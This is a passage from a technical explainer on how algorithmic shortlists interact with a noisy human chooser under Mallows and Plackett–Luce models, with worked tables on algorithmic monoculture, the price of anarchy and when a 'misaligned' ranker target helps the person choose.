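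Of the two film viewers from earlier, one values the films at 10, 9 and 1, and the other at 10, 2 and 1. With φ = 1 and a shortlist of two, each viewer picks x_1 2.8 percentage points more often than when choosing alone, x_3 2.8 percentage points less often, and x_2 just as often. Both therefore gain about 0.25 in expected utility, the first going from 8.94 to 9.19 and the second from 7.23 to 7.48. The value of the second-best film doesn't affect the gain here, although it has a large effect on each viewer's overall expected utility.

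### When one party is more accurate

Equal accuracy is a special case, and a large enough difference destroys complementarity. Keep three items, a shortlist of two and a person with φ_h = 1, who finds x_1 66.5% of the time alone, and vary the ranker:

| Ranker's accuracy φ_a | Ranker alone | Together | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 63.0% | person alone |
| 0.8 | 60.6% | 67.2% | together |
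| 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | together |
| 1.1 | 69.3% | 70.1% | together |
| 1.5 | 78.6% | 72.2% | ranker alone |

A poor ranker leaves out x_1 too often. With a very good one, the person does harm by overruling it.

Donahue and colleagues derive the exact limits. Write a for exp(φ_a) and h for exp(φ_h). The pair beats the person alone when

a² + ah > h + h²

and beats the ranker alone when

h³ + 2h² > a(1 + h + h²)

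Complementarity requires both. For four levels of the person's accuracy, the inequalities give these ranges:

| Person's accuracy φ_h | Complementarity for φ_a between |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.74 and 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.61 and 2.10 |
| 3 | 2.55 and 3.04 |

The ranges extend further below the person's accuracy than above it. At φ_h = 1, she benefits from a ranker that would find x_1 just 58.7% of the time on its own, almost 8 points less often than she does. But a ranker that would find it more than 70.4% of the time, 4 points more often than she does, should choose by itself. For every φ_h, Donahue and colleagues prove complementarity with a less accurate ranker as long as φ_a is at least φ_h/1.3 and at least φ_h − 0.3. They also prove that complementarity fails whenever φ_h is at least 1 and φ_a exceeds it by 0.15 or more. When φ_h is below 1, their proof of complementarity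 covers rankers with φ_a up to 10% above φ_h, although the lemma states only 1%.

The person's accuracy matters more because she makes the final choice. A ranker with φ_a = 1 already puts x_1 on the shortlist 91.0% of the time, so making it more accurate can add little. With a perfect ranker, a person with φ_h = 1 would still have to choose between x_1 and x_2, and she would pick x_1 73.1% of the time. A perfect person paired with a ranker at φ_a = 1 would pick x_1 whenever it was on the shortlist, so she would succeed 91.0% of the time.

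So if two parties differ in accuracy, the more accurate one should choose last. Donahue and colleagues prove this for three items and a shortlist of two. Their statement of the result reverses the inequality, but the proof gives the right direction, and a numerical check agrees. With accuracies of 2 and 1, the pair finds x_1 82.3% of the time if the person is more accurate and 73.3% if the ranker is. At these accuracies, though, both are worse than letting the more accurate party choose alone, which succeeds 86.7% of the time. In the simulations with ten items and normal errors, the region of complementarity was lopsided in the same way.

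### Firms that share a ranking

A second, independent ranking can also help competitors. Kleinberg and Raghavan study two firms that hire in random order, one person each, from the same pool of candidates. A candidate is worth the same to both firms. Each firm follows either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of everyone else's, or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm using it. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when everyone relies on one algorithm.

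Suppose the evaluators and the algorithm are equally accurate and the first firm has hired the algorithm's top candidate. Like the hiring committee described earlier, the second firm can take the next name on the list or use a fresh ranking, in this case from its own evaluator. If there are three candidates, φ = 1 and only x_1 has value, the second firm hires x_1 24.47% of the time by taking the next name and 27.24% of the time by using its evaluator. The difference of 2.77 percentage points is exactly the gain from the shortlist.

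The two gains are equal because they come from the same comparison. If the first firm hires x_2, the second has to choose between x_1 and x_3. A fresh ranking orders them correctly 84.4% of the time, but the ranking that wrongly put x_2 first does so only 73.1%. In the Mallows model, x_2 comes first as often as it comes last, so this situation also arises 24.5% of the time.

The equality is special to the Mallows model. In a Plackett–Luce model, we can make each item worth s more than the next and choose s so that x_1 again comes first 66.5% of the time. A shortlist of two then raises the person's success rate to 72.9%, a gain of 6.3 points. This happens because a ranking with x_2 last has x_3 above x_2, which suggests that x_3 is ranked too high. The second firm, like the committee, gains nothing from a fresh ranking under this model. The benefit of a shortlist therefore depends less on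 the noise model than the second firm's benefit from a fresh ranking does.

### When a better algorithm makes both firms worse off

Now let the algorithm be somewhat more accurate than the evaluators, with φ = 1.15 against φ = 1. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring x_1, averaged over the two possible orders:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 49.4% |
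| Firm uses its own evaluator | 45.3% | 46.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. But when both use it, each hires x_1 in 46.5% of cases, compared with 46.9% when both use their own evaluators. The same conflict arises whenever the algorithm's φ is between about 1.08 and 1.23. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. Above it, the algorithm is so accurate that both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the conflict to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

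They prove that such an algorithm exists for every level of human accuracy if the noise model meets two conditions:

- *Preference for the first position*: when two independent, equally accurate rankings have different candidates in first place, the first candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. This is equivalent to saying that the second firm prefers an independent ranking to the shared one.
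- *Preference for weaker competition*: the second firm does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

In the proof, the algorithm starts out as accurate as the evaluators and gradually improves. At first, by the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. At some point (φ = 1.08 in the example), the firm becomes indifferent between its evaluator and the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm using its evaluator would do better if its rival also used an evaluator, so both firms would be better off with their evaluators than sharing the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they still do worse than if both used their evaluators.

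The Mallows model meets both conditions for any number of candidates and any values. For the first, let x_i be a better candidate than x_j. A ranking that begins with x_i, x_j is 1/q times as likely as one that begins with x_j, x_i. Requiring the other ranking to have a different favourite reduces this advantage, because two rankings agree on a good candidate more often than on a bad one. But it multiplies the advantage by at least q, so it can cancel the advantage but not reverse it, and it cancels it only when x_i is the best candidate and x_j the worst. The second condition holds because a more accurate rival takes the best candidates more often, and under Mallows errors losing those candidates always hurts the second firm the most.

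Random utility models can violate either condition, even with three candidates. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples, candidates x_1, x_2 and x_3 are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0. An evaluator sees each value correctly 90% of the time, 1 too high 5% of the time and 1 too low 5% of the time. The first firm nearly always hires x_1, leaving x_2 and x_3. A ranking with x_1 on top is slightly less likely than an independent ranking to have x_3 too high, since that error could have pushed x_1 off the top. The second firm therefore does better with the shared ranking than with an independent one, though by less than 0.001.

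In the counterexample to the second condition, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the errors are usually 1 up or down and very occasionally 10. When the first firm becomes more accurate, it hires x_2 more often and x_3 less often, but hires x_1 just as often. This helps the second firm. If x_2 is gone, the second firm chooses between x_1 and x_3, almost always gets x_1, and earns about 3. If x_3 is gone, it chooses between x_1 and x_2, makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, and earns about 2.75 on average. Removing a good candidate can thus help the next firm to choose, if that candidate is easy to mistake for the best one.

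### How large the loss can be

In the known examples, the harm from sharing an algorithm is small. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the firms lose about 4% of their total value, with three candidates whose values are uniformly distributed around zero and normally distributed errors. With three firms, four candidates and Mallows accuracies of 0.69 for the algorithm and 0.56 for the evaluators, each firm earns 0.551 instead of 0.552 when they share the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan left a general limit on the harm as an open question.

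Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, bound how much value firms can lose when each chooses a ranking in its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The *price of anarchy* is the highest total value the firms could achieve by coordinating, divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its own choice. They prove that it is at most 2, so self-interested firms in equilibrium always achieve at least half the value they could by coordinating. The bound holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. In the example with φ = 1.15, the firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator. One of them then hires x_1 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% when both use the algorithm, so the ratio is only 1.02.

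The proof starts from the candidates that the firms would hire if they coordinated as well as possible. In the equilibrium, earlier firms take some of these candidates before the firms that would have hired them under coordination get to choose. If the taken candidates account for at least half of the best possible value, the equilibrium also achieves at least half, since those candidates have been hired. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firms that would have hired the remaining candidates choose. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use under coordination and hire someone who is, on average, at least as valuable as its candidate who is still available. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much value.

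The step about switching needs the weaker form of inversion-monotonicity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. This condition holds for the Mallows model and for all random utility models with independent, identically distributed, log-concave errors, such as normal, Laplace and Gumbel errors. The bound therefore covers the Plackett–Luce model and the case of 15 candidates with Laplace errors, where Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition fails.

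No smaller bound holds for every number of firms, as an example with n firms and 2^n candidates shows. One candidate is worth 1, another slightly less, and the rest nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the others at random. A second always puts the two valuable candidates somewhere in the first n places. The firms hire both valuable candidates if they all use the second ranking, but almost always hire only the best one if they all use the first. A single firm that switches from the first ranking to the second gains nothing, because it still has only about one chance in n of hiring a valuable candidate, and when it does hire one, it is usually the slightly less valuable of the two. As n grows, the ratio of the total value hired with the second ranking to that with the first approaches 2.

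Systematic bias can break the assumption, for example if evaluators tend to rank one group of candidates too low. Suppose the correct order of a pair is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, with everything else in the ranking fixed. The bound then becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.23 for δ = 0.1. If rankings can violate the assumption without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The bound also requires that no candidate has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if some hires cost a firm more than they contribute, sharing an algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

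## Why can a misaligned ranker beat an aligned one?

In the route example, a misaligned ranker helped Alice, the driver, by hiding the route that she sometimes mistook for the best one. To find out when misalignment helps, Song and colleagues compare pairs of rankers whose targets differ by a single swap of two items.

### What one swap does

In Lemma 1, Song and colleagues compare two equally accurate rankers whose targets are the same except that x_i and x_j are swapped. The first ranker's target puts x_i above x_j, and x_i is the better of the two in the person's true ranking. The other items can be in any order, so the first ranker need not be aligned. Song and colleagues state that, for any inversion-monotonic and label-invariant noise model, the person picks x_i less often with the second ranker than with the first, and picks every other item at least as often.

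The proof compares the two rankers one shortlist at a time:

1. If a shortlist contains both x_i and x_j, or neither, the two rankers show it equally often, because exchanging the two names leaves the set unchanged.
2. The remaining shortlists come in pairs that are identical except that one contains x_i and the other x_j. The first ranker shows the version with x_i more often, because x_i is higher in its target. For the second ranker the two probabilities are reversed. The swap therefore moves some probability from the version with x_i to the version with x_j, and has no other effect.
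3. Any third item x_r on such a shortlist comes first more often when its rival is x_j. To see why, consider a realised ranking in which x_r would win against x_i but lose to x_j. Exchanging x_i and x_j gives a ranking in which x_r would win against x_j but lose to x_i, and the exchange corrects an error, so the new ranking is more likely.

The person picks x_i less often because she sees it less often, and x_j more often because she sees it more often. She also picks the other items more often because they compete with a weaker item.

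With three items, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both parties, swapping x_2 and x_3 in an aligned ranker's target has this effect:

| Shortlist | Target x_1, x_2, x_3 | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 | She picks x_1 from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 73.1% |
| x_1, x_3 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| x_2, x_3 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0% |

Both rankers include x_1 in the shortlist 91.0% of the time. The swap moves 42 percentage points of probability from the first shortlist to the second, where her success rate is 11.3 points higher. She therefore picks x_1 74.0% of the time instead of 69.3%.

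The third step requires another item on the shortlist, so a swap cannot help x_r when k = 1. When k = m, the person sees every item, so the target makes no difference. With an error-free ranker, a swap matters only if it moves an item into or out of the first k places.

### When the swap raises expected utility

The probabilities of picking the various items add up to 1, so x_i loses exactly as much probability as the other items gain together. If Δ_r is the increase for x_r, then

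change in expected utility = sum over all r ≠ i of Δ_r · (v_r − v_i)

No Δ_r is negative. The swap therefore helps to the extent that probability moves from x_i to better items, and hurts to the extent that it moves to worse ones. Song and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers the two cases in which the direction is certain:

- If x_i and x_j both have the lowest value of all the items, no item is worth less than x_i, and the swap helps.
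- If x_i has the highest value, no item is worth more, and the swap hurts.

When x_i has an intermediate value, the result depends on how far apart the values are.

The first case may seem puzzling because it requires one worthless item to rank above another. This can happen when the doctor chooses a label for a medical record. Every wrong label is worthless, but she may find some much more plausible than others. The true ranking then has to put the more plausible wrong labels higher, even though all the wrong labels have the same value.

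This also limits the result, because swapping two worthless items changes nothing if she is equally likely to choose either by mistake. In a Plackett–Luce model whose errors depend only on the values, she is equally likely to choose any of the equally worthless items, so when only x_1 has value, every top-aligned target gives the same result. A designer can gain from misalignment among worthless items only if she is more likely to choose some of them than others and the designer knows which.

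### All six targets for three items

With three items there are only six possible targets. At φ = 1, the ranker shows the first two items of its target 66.5% of the time, the first and third 24.5% of the time, and the second and third 9.0% of the time. Multiplying these by the person's chances of choosing each item from each pair gives the following results:

| Target ranking | She picks x_1 | She picks x_2 | She picks x_3 |
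|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_3, x_2 | 74.0% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| x_1, x_2, x_3 (aligned) | 69.3% | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| none (she chooses alone) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| x_3, x_1, x_2 | 62.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| x_2, x_1, x_3 | 56.2% | 35.8% | 8.0% |
| x_3, x_2, x_1 | 27.2% | 51.1% | 21.7% |
| x_2, x_3, x_1 | 25.5% | 55.2% | 19.3% |

If only x_1 has value, four of the five misaligned targets leave her worse off than she would be without a ranker. The last two are even worse than a ranker that picks two items at random, which would let her find x_1 52.5% of the time.

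Only one of the five misaligned rankers in the table helps, so misalignment is not useful in itself. That ranker differs from the person only in the order of the items she should reject, and it puts the less tempting ones higher. Song and colleagues attribute the benefit of misalignment to the algorithm making different mistakes from the person's, which she may find easier to correct. But all five rankers make different mistakes from hers, so that difference alone does not explain the benefit.

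Making an aligned ranker more accurate cannot match this gain. If we keep the person at φ_h = 1 and vary the aligned ranker's accuracy, her success rate peaks at 73.5%, when φ_a is about 2.6, which is still below the 74.0% she gets from the misaligned ranker at φ_a = 1. With a perfect aligned ranker, the rate falls slightly, to 73.1%. An imperfect aligned ranker sometimes shows x_3 in place of x_2, which helps her for the same reason that the misaligned target does.

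Theorem 1 does not rank every pair of targets in the table. It ranks two targets only if a series of swaps leads from one to the other and the swaps either all help or all hurt. No such series connects the aligned target with x_3, x_1, x_2, because one of the swaps needed helps, putting x_3 above x_2, and the other hurts, putting x_3 above x_1.

Which of these two targets does better depends on how accurate the ranker is. At φ_a = 1, the aligned target is ahead by 69.3% to 62.7%. At φ_a = 2, with the person still at φ_h = 1, the target that puts her worst item first is ahead by 74.3% to 73.3%. A ranker this accurate nearly always keeps x_1 on the shortlist even if its target puts x_1 second, so the demotion does little harm, while the weaker competitor still helps. The target x_1, x_3, x_2 reaches 81.7% because it ranks x_1 first and also favors the weaker competitor for the other place.

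### The best and worst targets

If only x_1 has value, repeated swaps lead from any target to the best one. If x_1 is not first, exchange it with the item that is. Then look for two worthless items that are in the same order as in her true ranking, and exchange them. Theorem 1 guarantees that each of these swaps helps, and no more are possible once the target is

x_1, x_m, x_(m−1), …, x_2

This is the best target in Song and colleagues' Theorem 2. Reversing the argument gives the worst target, x_2, x_3, …, x_m, x_1. The worst target agrees with the person about every pair that doesn't include x_1, while the best target disagrees with her about all of those pairs. With ten items, the best target orders 36 pairs differently from her and the worst only 9, so the number of pairwise disagreements is a poor guide to how useful a ranker is.

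The following figures are for shortlists of two, where the person and the ranker are equally accurate. The last column gives the probability that x_1 is on the shortlist. This probability is the same for every ranker with a top-aligned target, and the person's success rate with such a ranker cannot exceed it.

| Items and accuracy | Alone | Aligned target | Best target | x_1 on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
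| 3 items, φ = 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 74.0% | 91.0% |
| 4 items, φ = 1 | 64.4% | 68.3% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| 10 items, φ = 1 | 63.2% | 67.9% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| 10 items, φ = 0.47 | 37.8% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 61.5% |

With ten items at φ = 1, the best target almost eliminates the person's own errors. The alternative to x_1 is then usually x_10, which she ranks above x_1 less than one time in a thousand. In nearly all the remaining failures, the ranker left x_1 out. With the worst target, she finds x_1 about once in 4,000 attempts.

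The gain grows partly because φ is held fixed as items are added. The final row instead keeps the share of wrong pairs the same as for three items at φ = 1, and the best target still beats the aligned one by 13 points.

The same is true of longer shortlists. If a ranker shows three of four items at φ = 1, the success rate is 66.4% with the aligned target and 74.0% with the best target. The ranker most often leaves out x_4 with the aligned target and x_2 with the best target.

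Song and colleagues extend the theorem to a person who values her best d items equally and the rest not at all. Her best target puts x_1, …, x_d first, in her own order, and then lists the other items in reverse order.

The two parts of this target run in opposite directions because she should choose the items in one and reject those in the other. Suppose that x_1 and x_2 are equally valuable and x_3 and x_4 are worthless. It might seem that the order of x_1 and x_2 in the target could not matter. But when only one of them reaches the shortlist, it should be the one she is less likely to pass over for a worthless item, and that is x_1. With a shortlist of two at φ = 1, she ends up with one of the valuable items this often:

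| Target ranking | She picks x_1 or x_2 |
|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_4, x_3 | 93.9% |
| x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 (aligned) | 92.3% |
| x_2, x_1, x_3, x_4 | 90.4% |
| none (she chooses alone) | 88.1% |

### An exact formula for shortlists of two

When k = 2, there is a short formula for the effect of a swap on expected utility, whatever the items are worth. A person who has to choose between x_i and x_r gets v_r, unless she ranks x_i first, in which case she gets v_i. Her expected utility from this pair is therefore

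v_r − (v_r − v_i) · P(x_i above x_r)

The swap replaces some shortlists {x_i, x_r} with {x_j, x_r}. The amount of probability it moves is

ψ_r = P(the first ranker shows {x_i, x_r}) − P(the first ranker shows {x_j, x_r})

which is never negative. (Song and colleagues' main text misprints this weight as a probability minus itself, but their appendix has it right.) Subtracting the expected utility of the old pair from that of the new one, and adding up over all the other items, gives

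change in expected utility = sum over r ≠ i, j of ψ_r · [(v_r − v_i) · P(x_i above x_r) − (v_r − v_j) · P(x_j above x_r)]

If x_r is better than both x_i and x_j, each product in the brackets is the value lost through a mistake times the probability of that mistake. The first product is for mistakenly choosing x_i and the second is for mistakenly choosing x_j. The swap makes mistakes rarer, because she is less likely to rank x_j above x_r than to rank x_i above it, but each mistake loses at least as much value, because x_j is worth no more than x_i. She gains if the first effect is larger than the second.

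A swap can help only through items that are better than both x_i and x_j. If x_r lies between them, she gets at least v_r from the old pair and at most v_r from the new one. If x_r is worse than both, x_i is worth at least as much as x_j, and she chooses x_i over x_r more reliably than she would choose x_j. Demoting x_1 therefore always hurts, because no item is better than x_1.

The three-item example has only one term per swap. Let x_1 be worth 1 and the other items nothing. Swapping x_2 and x_3 in the aligned target changes expected utility by

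(0.665 − 0.245) · (0.269 − 0.156) ≈ +0.048

Here 0.269 and 0.156 are the probabilities that she ranks x_2 and x_3, respectively, above x_1. Swapping x_1 and x_2 instead leaves x_3 as the third item, and the change is

(0.245 − 0.090) · (0 − 0.844) ≈ −0.131

That takes her from 69.3% to 56.2%, as in the table of six targets. In this example, the harmful swap lowers the percentage by almost three times as much as the helpful one raises it. A designer who is unsure which item is the person's favourite therefore takes a considerable risk by departing from her ranking near the top.

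With four items, exchanging x_2 and x_4 turns the aligned target directly into the best one. The only term that isn't zero is the one for x_1:

(0.586 − 0.079) · (0.269 − 0.083) ≈ +0.094

This explains the rise from 68.3% to 77.8%. The same reasoning applies for k > 2, but each term compares two whole shortlists, so the formula no longer reduces to comparisons between two items.

### Leaving out the most likely answer

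The same mechanism appears in research on *prediction sets*, in which a classifier narrows down the possible labels for a case and an expert chooses from those that remain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels. Given what the classifier can observe, label 1 is correct with probability 40%, label 2 with 35% and label 3 with 25%.

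The expert is bad at recognising label 1. When it is correct, she is equally likely to choose any of the three labels. When label 2 or 3 is correct, she chooses it 60% of the time and label 1 the other 40%. If she sees all three labels, she is right 49% of the time. The best set leaves out label 1, even though it is the most likely answer. She then always fails when label 1 is correct, but she is always right otherwise because she never confuses labels 2 and 3, so she is right 60% of the time overall.

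This is consistent with the rule that demoting x_1 hurts, because x_1 in that rule is the item that is really best. Here the best label differs from case to case, and the classifier can't identify it. Label 1 is the best guess overall, but in the 60% of cases where it is wrong, it draws the expert away from the right answer.

*Conformal prediction*, the standard way to build such sets, cannot produce this solution. In its usual forms, it adds labels from most to least probable according to the classifier, up to a cut-off, so any set that contains label 2 or 3 also contains label 1. It resembles an aligned ranker, except that its sets can vary in size.

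De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating the best accuracy to within any factor smaller than the number of labels. Song and colleagues can find their best target without a search because they assume that one known item is best and that all the person's errors follow a single ranking. De Toni and colleagues allow a different pattern of confusion for each correct label. A designer who has only a table of which labels experts confuse faces something closer to De Toni and colleagues' harder problem.

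De Toni and colleagues' greedy algorithm builds sets by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, and keeps the best set it finds. The expert's estimated accuracy with these sets is at least as high as with sets from conformal prediction that follows the classifier's order. In simulations with synthetic and real expert predictions, the algorithm found nearly optimal sets.

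### How this differs from the decoy effect

Putting a weak item next to a good one may resemble the *decoy effect* from consumer research, also called the attraction effect. Adding an inferior option makes people choose one of the original options more often. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. In a second group, which could also choose a plain pen, 46% took the nice pen and 2% took the plain one.

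Such a result is impossible in the models behind Song and colleagues' theorems. These models satisfy *regularity*, meaning that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. According to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), most standard models of choice satisfy regularity, including those in which people choose from a ranking. If x_1 comes first among three items in a realised ranking, it also comes first when one of the other two is missing, so adding the third item can't make x_1 more likely to be chosen.

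At φ = 1, the person picks x_1 from {x_1, x_2} 73.1% of the time. Adding x_3 lowers this to 66.5%, while replacing x_2 with x_3 raises it to 84.4%. The misaligned ranker helps by removing x_2. Item x_3 only fills the shortlist's second place and does not make x_1 more attractive.

Real choosers may still violate regularity. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported the first violations, using decoys that were clearly inferior to one option but not to the other. Researchers have since found this attraction effect in many settings, but *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) notes a growing number of weak, null or reversed results, including a test with films that found no effect. In its own experiments, people chose among shapes, and the effect appeared with stars designed so that the decoy was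 clearly inferior to only one of the others. The effect disappeared with rectangles, which had the same triangular layout but a weaker contrast of this kind.

The decoy effect requires at least three options, so it cannot arise within a shortlist of two. On a longer shortlist, it could help or hurt a misaligned ranker. A low-value item that is clearly a worse version of x_1 might draw the person towards x_1, adding to the gain that the theorems predict. But if the item is clearly a worse version of x_2, and x_2 is also on the shortlist, it might draw her towards x_2.

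## How does the spread of item values decide which ranker is best?

If only x_1 has value, the best ranker puts it first and reverses the rest of the person's ranking. If the person likes x_2 almost as much as x_1, the same reversal often hides an item she would have liked. Between these cases, there is a point where the aligned and misaligned rankers are equally good. For three items, a short formula gives that point.

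### Three items worth 1, t and 0

Let x_1 be worth 1, x_2 worth t and x_3 worth 0, with t between 0 and 1. These numbers can stand for any three values, because adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which ranker is best. Only the position of x_2 between the worst item and the best matters, and t measures it. For the film viewer with values 10, 9 and 1, t = (9 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.89, and for the one with values 10, 2 and 1, t = 0.11.

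With a shortlist of two, only two targets can be best. Demoting x_1 always hurts, which leaves the aligned target and x_1, x_3, x_2. By the formula for shortlists of two, moving from the first to the second changes expected utility by

ψ_1 · [(1 − t) · P(x_2 above x_1) − P(x_3 above x_1)]

where ψ_1 is the amount of probability that moves from the shortlist {x_1, x_2} to {x_1, x_3}. The person picks x_3 by mistake less often than x_2, but that mistake loses the full value of x_1.

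In the Mallows model, P(x_2 above x_1) is q_h/(1 + q_h), and P(x_3 above x_1) is q_h²(2 + q_h)/((1 + q_h)(1 + q_h + q_h²)). Putting these into the brackets and simplifying shows that the misaligned ranker is better exactly when

t < (1 − q_h)/(1 + q_h + q_h²)

Song and colleagues do not state this threshold. It is a new derivation from their formula, as are the calculations from it below.

| Person's accuracy φ_h | She puts x_2 above x_1 | She puts x_3 above x_1 | Misaligned ranker is better if t is below |
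|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 30.2% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 15.6% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.0% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.90 |

The threshold rises with accuracy because an easier comparison reduces a more accurate person's mistakes by a larger proportion. At φ_h = 0.5, she mistakes x_3 for the best item almost as often as she mistakes x_2 for it, so replacing x_2 with x_3 prevents few mistakes and makes the remaining ones worse. At φ_h = 2, she makes the mistake a quarter as often with x_3, so the replacement helps unless the gap in value between x_1 and x_3 is more than four times the gap between x_1 and x_2.

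When t = 0.5 and φ = 1 for both parties, the aligned ranker gives her 0.693 + 0.5 · 0.245 ≈ 0.815 and the misaligned one gives her 0.740 + 0.5 · 0.132 ≈ 0.806. She gets 0.788 choosing alone, so both rankers help her. The aligned ranker helps her more, as expected when t is above the threshold of 0.42.

The ranker's accuracy φ_a does not appear in the threshold. It affects only ψ_1, which multiplies the whole expression. Writing t* for the threshold, the full change is

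change in expected utility = (1 − q_a)/(1 + q_a + q_a²) · q_h/(1 + q_h) · (t* − t)

A more accurate ranker therefore increases both the gain from a good choice of target and the loss from a bad one. With a person at φ_h = 1 and a ranker at φ_a = 1, the swap adds 0.048 when t = 0 and subtracts 0.066 when t = 1. With an error-free ranker, the gain is 0.113 and the loss is 0.156.

The change is also linear in t, so a designer who knows the person's accuracy but is unsure about t only needs to put the expected value of t into the formula.

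The two film viewers fall on opposite sides of the threshold. At φ = 1 for both parties, their expected utilities are:

| Values of the films | Alone | Aligned target | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 8.94 | 9.19 | 8.72 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 7.23 | 7.48 | 7.80 |

The two viewers have the same true ranking and make the same errors, but they need different rankers. For the first viewer, the misaligned ranker is even worse than no ranker. At this accuracy, that happens whenever t is above 0.67. The misaligned ranker would become the better one for her only if her accuracy reached about 2.9, where she orders neighbours correctly almost 95% of the time.

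Song and colleagues' simulations use values that fall exponentially, with item j worth an amount proportional to exp(−βj). For three items, this gives

t = 1/(1 + exp(β))

As the decay rate β goes to 0, the values become evenly spaced and t approaches 0.5. As β grows, t falls towards 0. The misaligned ranker is better once β exceeds 1.39 if φ_h = 0.5, or 0.32 if φ_h = 1. Above φ_h ≈ 1.19, the threshold exceeds 0.5, so the misaligned ranker is better at every decay rate.

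That last result depends on how the values are spread. Exponential decay never gives a t above 0.5, so it leaves out people like the first viewer, who has two good options and one bad one. The aligned ranker's advantage over the misaligned one is largest for such people.

### When errors depend on value

In the Mallows model, a larger gap in value only makes a mistake more costly. In the Plackett–Luce model, it also makes the mistake rarer. Suppose the person has to choose between a good item and a competitor worth x less. Her expected loss is the gap times the probability of a mistake:

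expected loss = x / (exp(x/s) + 1)

where s is the noise scale.

| Gap in value | She picks the worse item | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 37.8% | 0.19s |
| 1s | 26.9% | 0.27s |
| 1.28s | 21.8% | 0.28s |
| 3s | 4.7% | 0.14s |
| 5s | 0.7% | 0.03s |

The loss is small when the competing item is almost as good, because a mistake hardly matters, and when it is much worse, because she almost never picks it. The loss is largest when the competing item is moderately worse, by about 1.28s, and she picks it by mistake about one time in five.

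Replacing a competitor with a weaker one can therefore raise or lower the expected loss, depending on where the two gaps lie on this curve. If the original competitor is 0.5s below the good item, replacing it with one 1s below raises the expected loss from 0.19s to 0.27s, while replacing it with one 3s below lowers the loss to 0.14s. In this example, the new competitor has to be at least 2.5s below the good item to lower the expected loss.

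When three items x_1, x_2 and x_3 are worth 3, 2 and 0, which ranker is better depends on how noisy the person is. In the Plackett–Luce model, the expected loss from wrongly picking x_2 over x_1 equals that from wrongly picking x_3 over x_1 when exp(1/s) = 2, or s ≈ 1.44. She then makes the first mistake a third of the time, losing 1, and the second a ninth of the time, losing 3. The aligned ranker is better when she is noisier than this, and the misaligned ranker when she is less noisy. In the Mallows model, she has to be more accurate for the misaligned ranker to be better, confusing x_1 and x_2 less than 15.7% of the time. The threshold is higher in Plackett–Luce because x_3 is worth 3 less than x_1, so she recognises it as bad more easily than its place in the ranking would suggest.

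The two models also differ when t is small. With items worth 1, t and 0, the gain from misalignment at t = 0 is at its largest in the Mallows model but is zero in the Plackett–Luce model, as it is for any swap of two items worth 0. With s = 0.5, the misaligned ranker is better for every t between 0 and 0.63. With s above about 0.78, the misaligned ranker is never better, because all the gaps lie on the rising part of the curve.

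In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) find a similar irregularity when a planner decides which options to offer a population. People choose according to a random utility model. When their errors have the distribution behind the Plackett–Luce model, people do better under any given menu with more than one option as their errors shrink. But a numerical example shows that the best menu need not grow steadily as errors shrink, even though more accurate people need less protection from bad options.

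Manski and Sheshinski's planner offers a menu that contains no errors, and the problem is interesting only because people's preferences differ. If everyone had the same known preferences, the planner would impose the best option, just as an error-free ranker could show x_1 alone. But like the designer of a ranker, the planner needs to know both what people want and how they err to choose the right menu, and Manski and Sheshinski argue that a planner rarely knows enough about either. They warn other economists against overoptimistic claims to have found the best paternalistic policy.

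### Conditions for any number of items

With more than three items, swapping x_i and x_j affects several comparisons at once, and there is no single threshold. As in Lemma 1, the swap puts the better item, x_i, below x_j. Song and colleagues prove four sufficient conditions, two for each noise model. Each either guarantees that the swap hurts or guarantees that it helps. The proofs assume a shortlist of two.

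The simplest is Lemma 4, for the Plackett–Luce model. The swap hurts if

v_1 − v_j ≤ 1.27 · s

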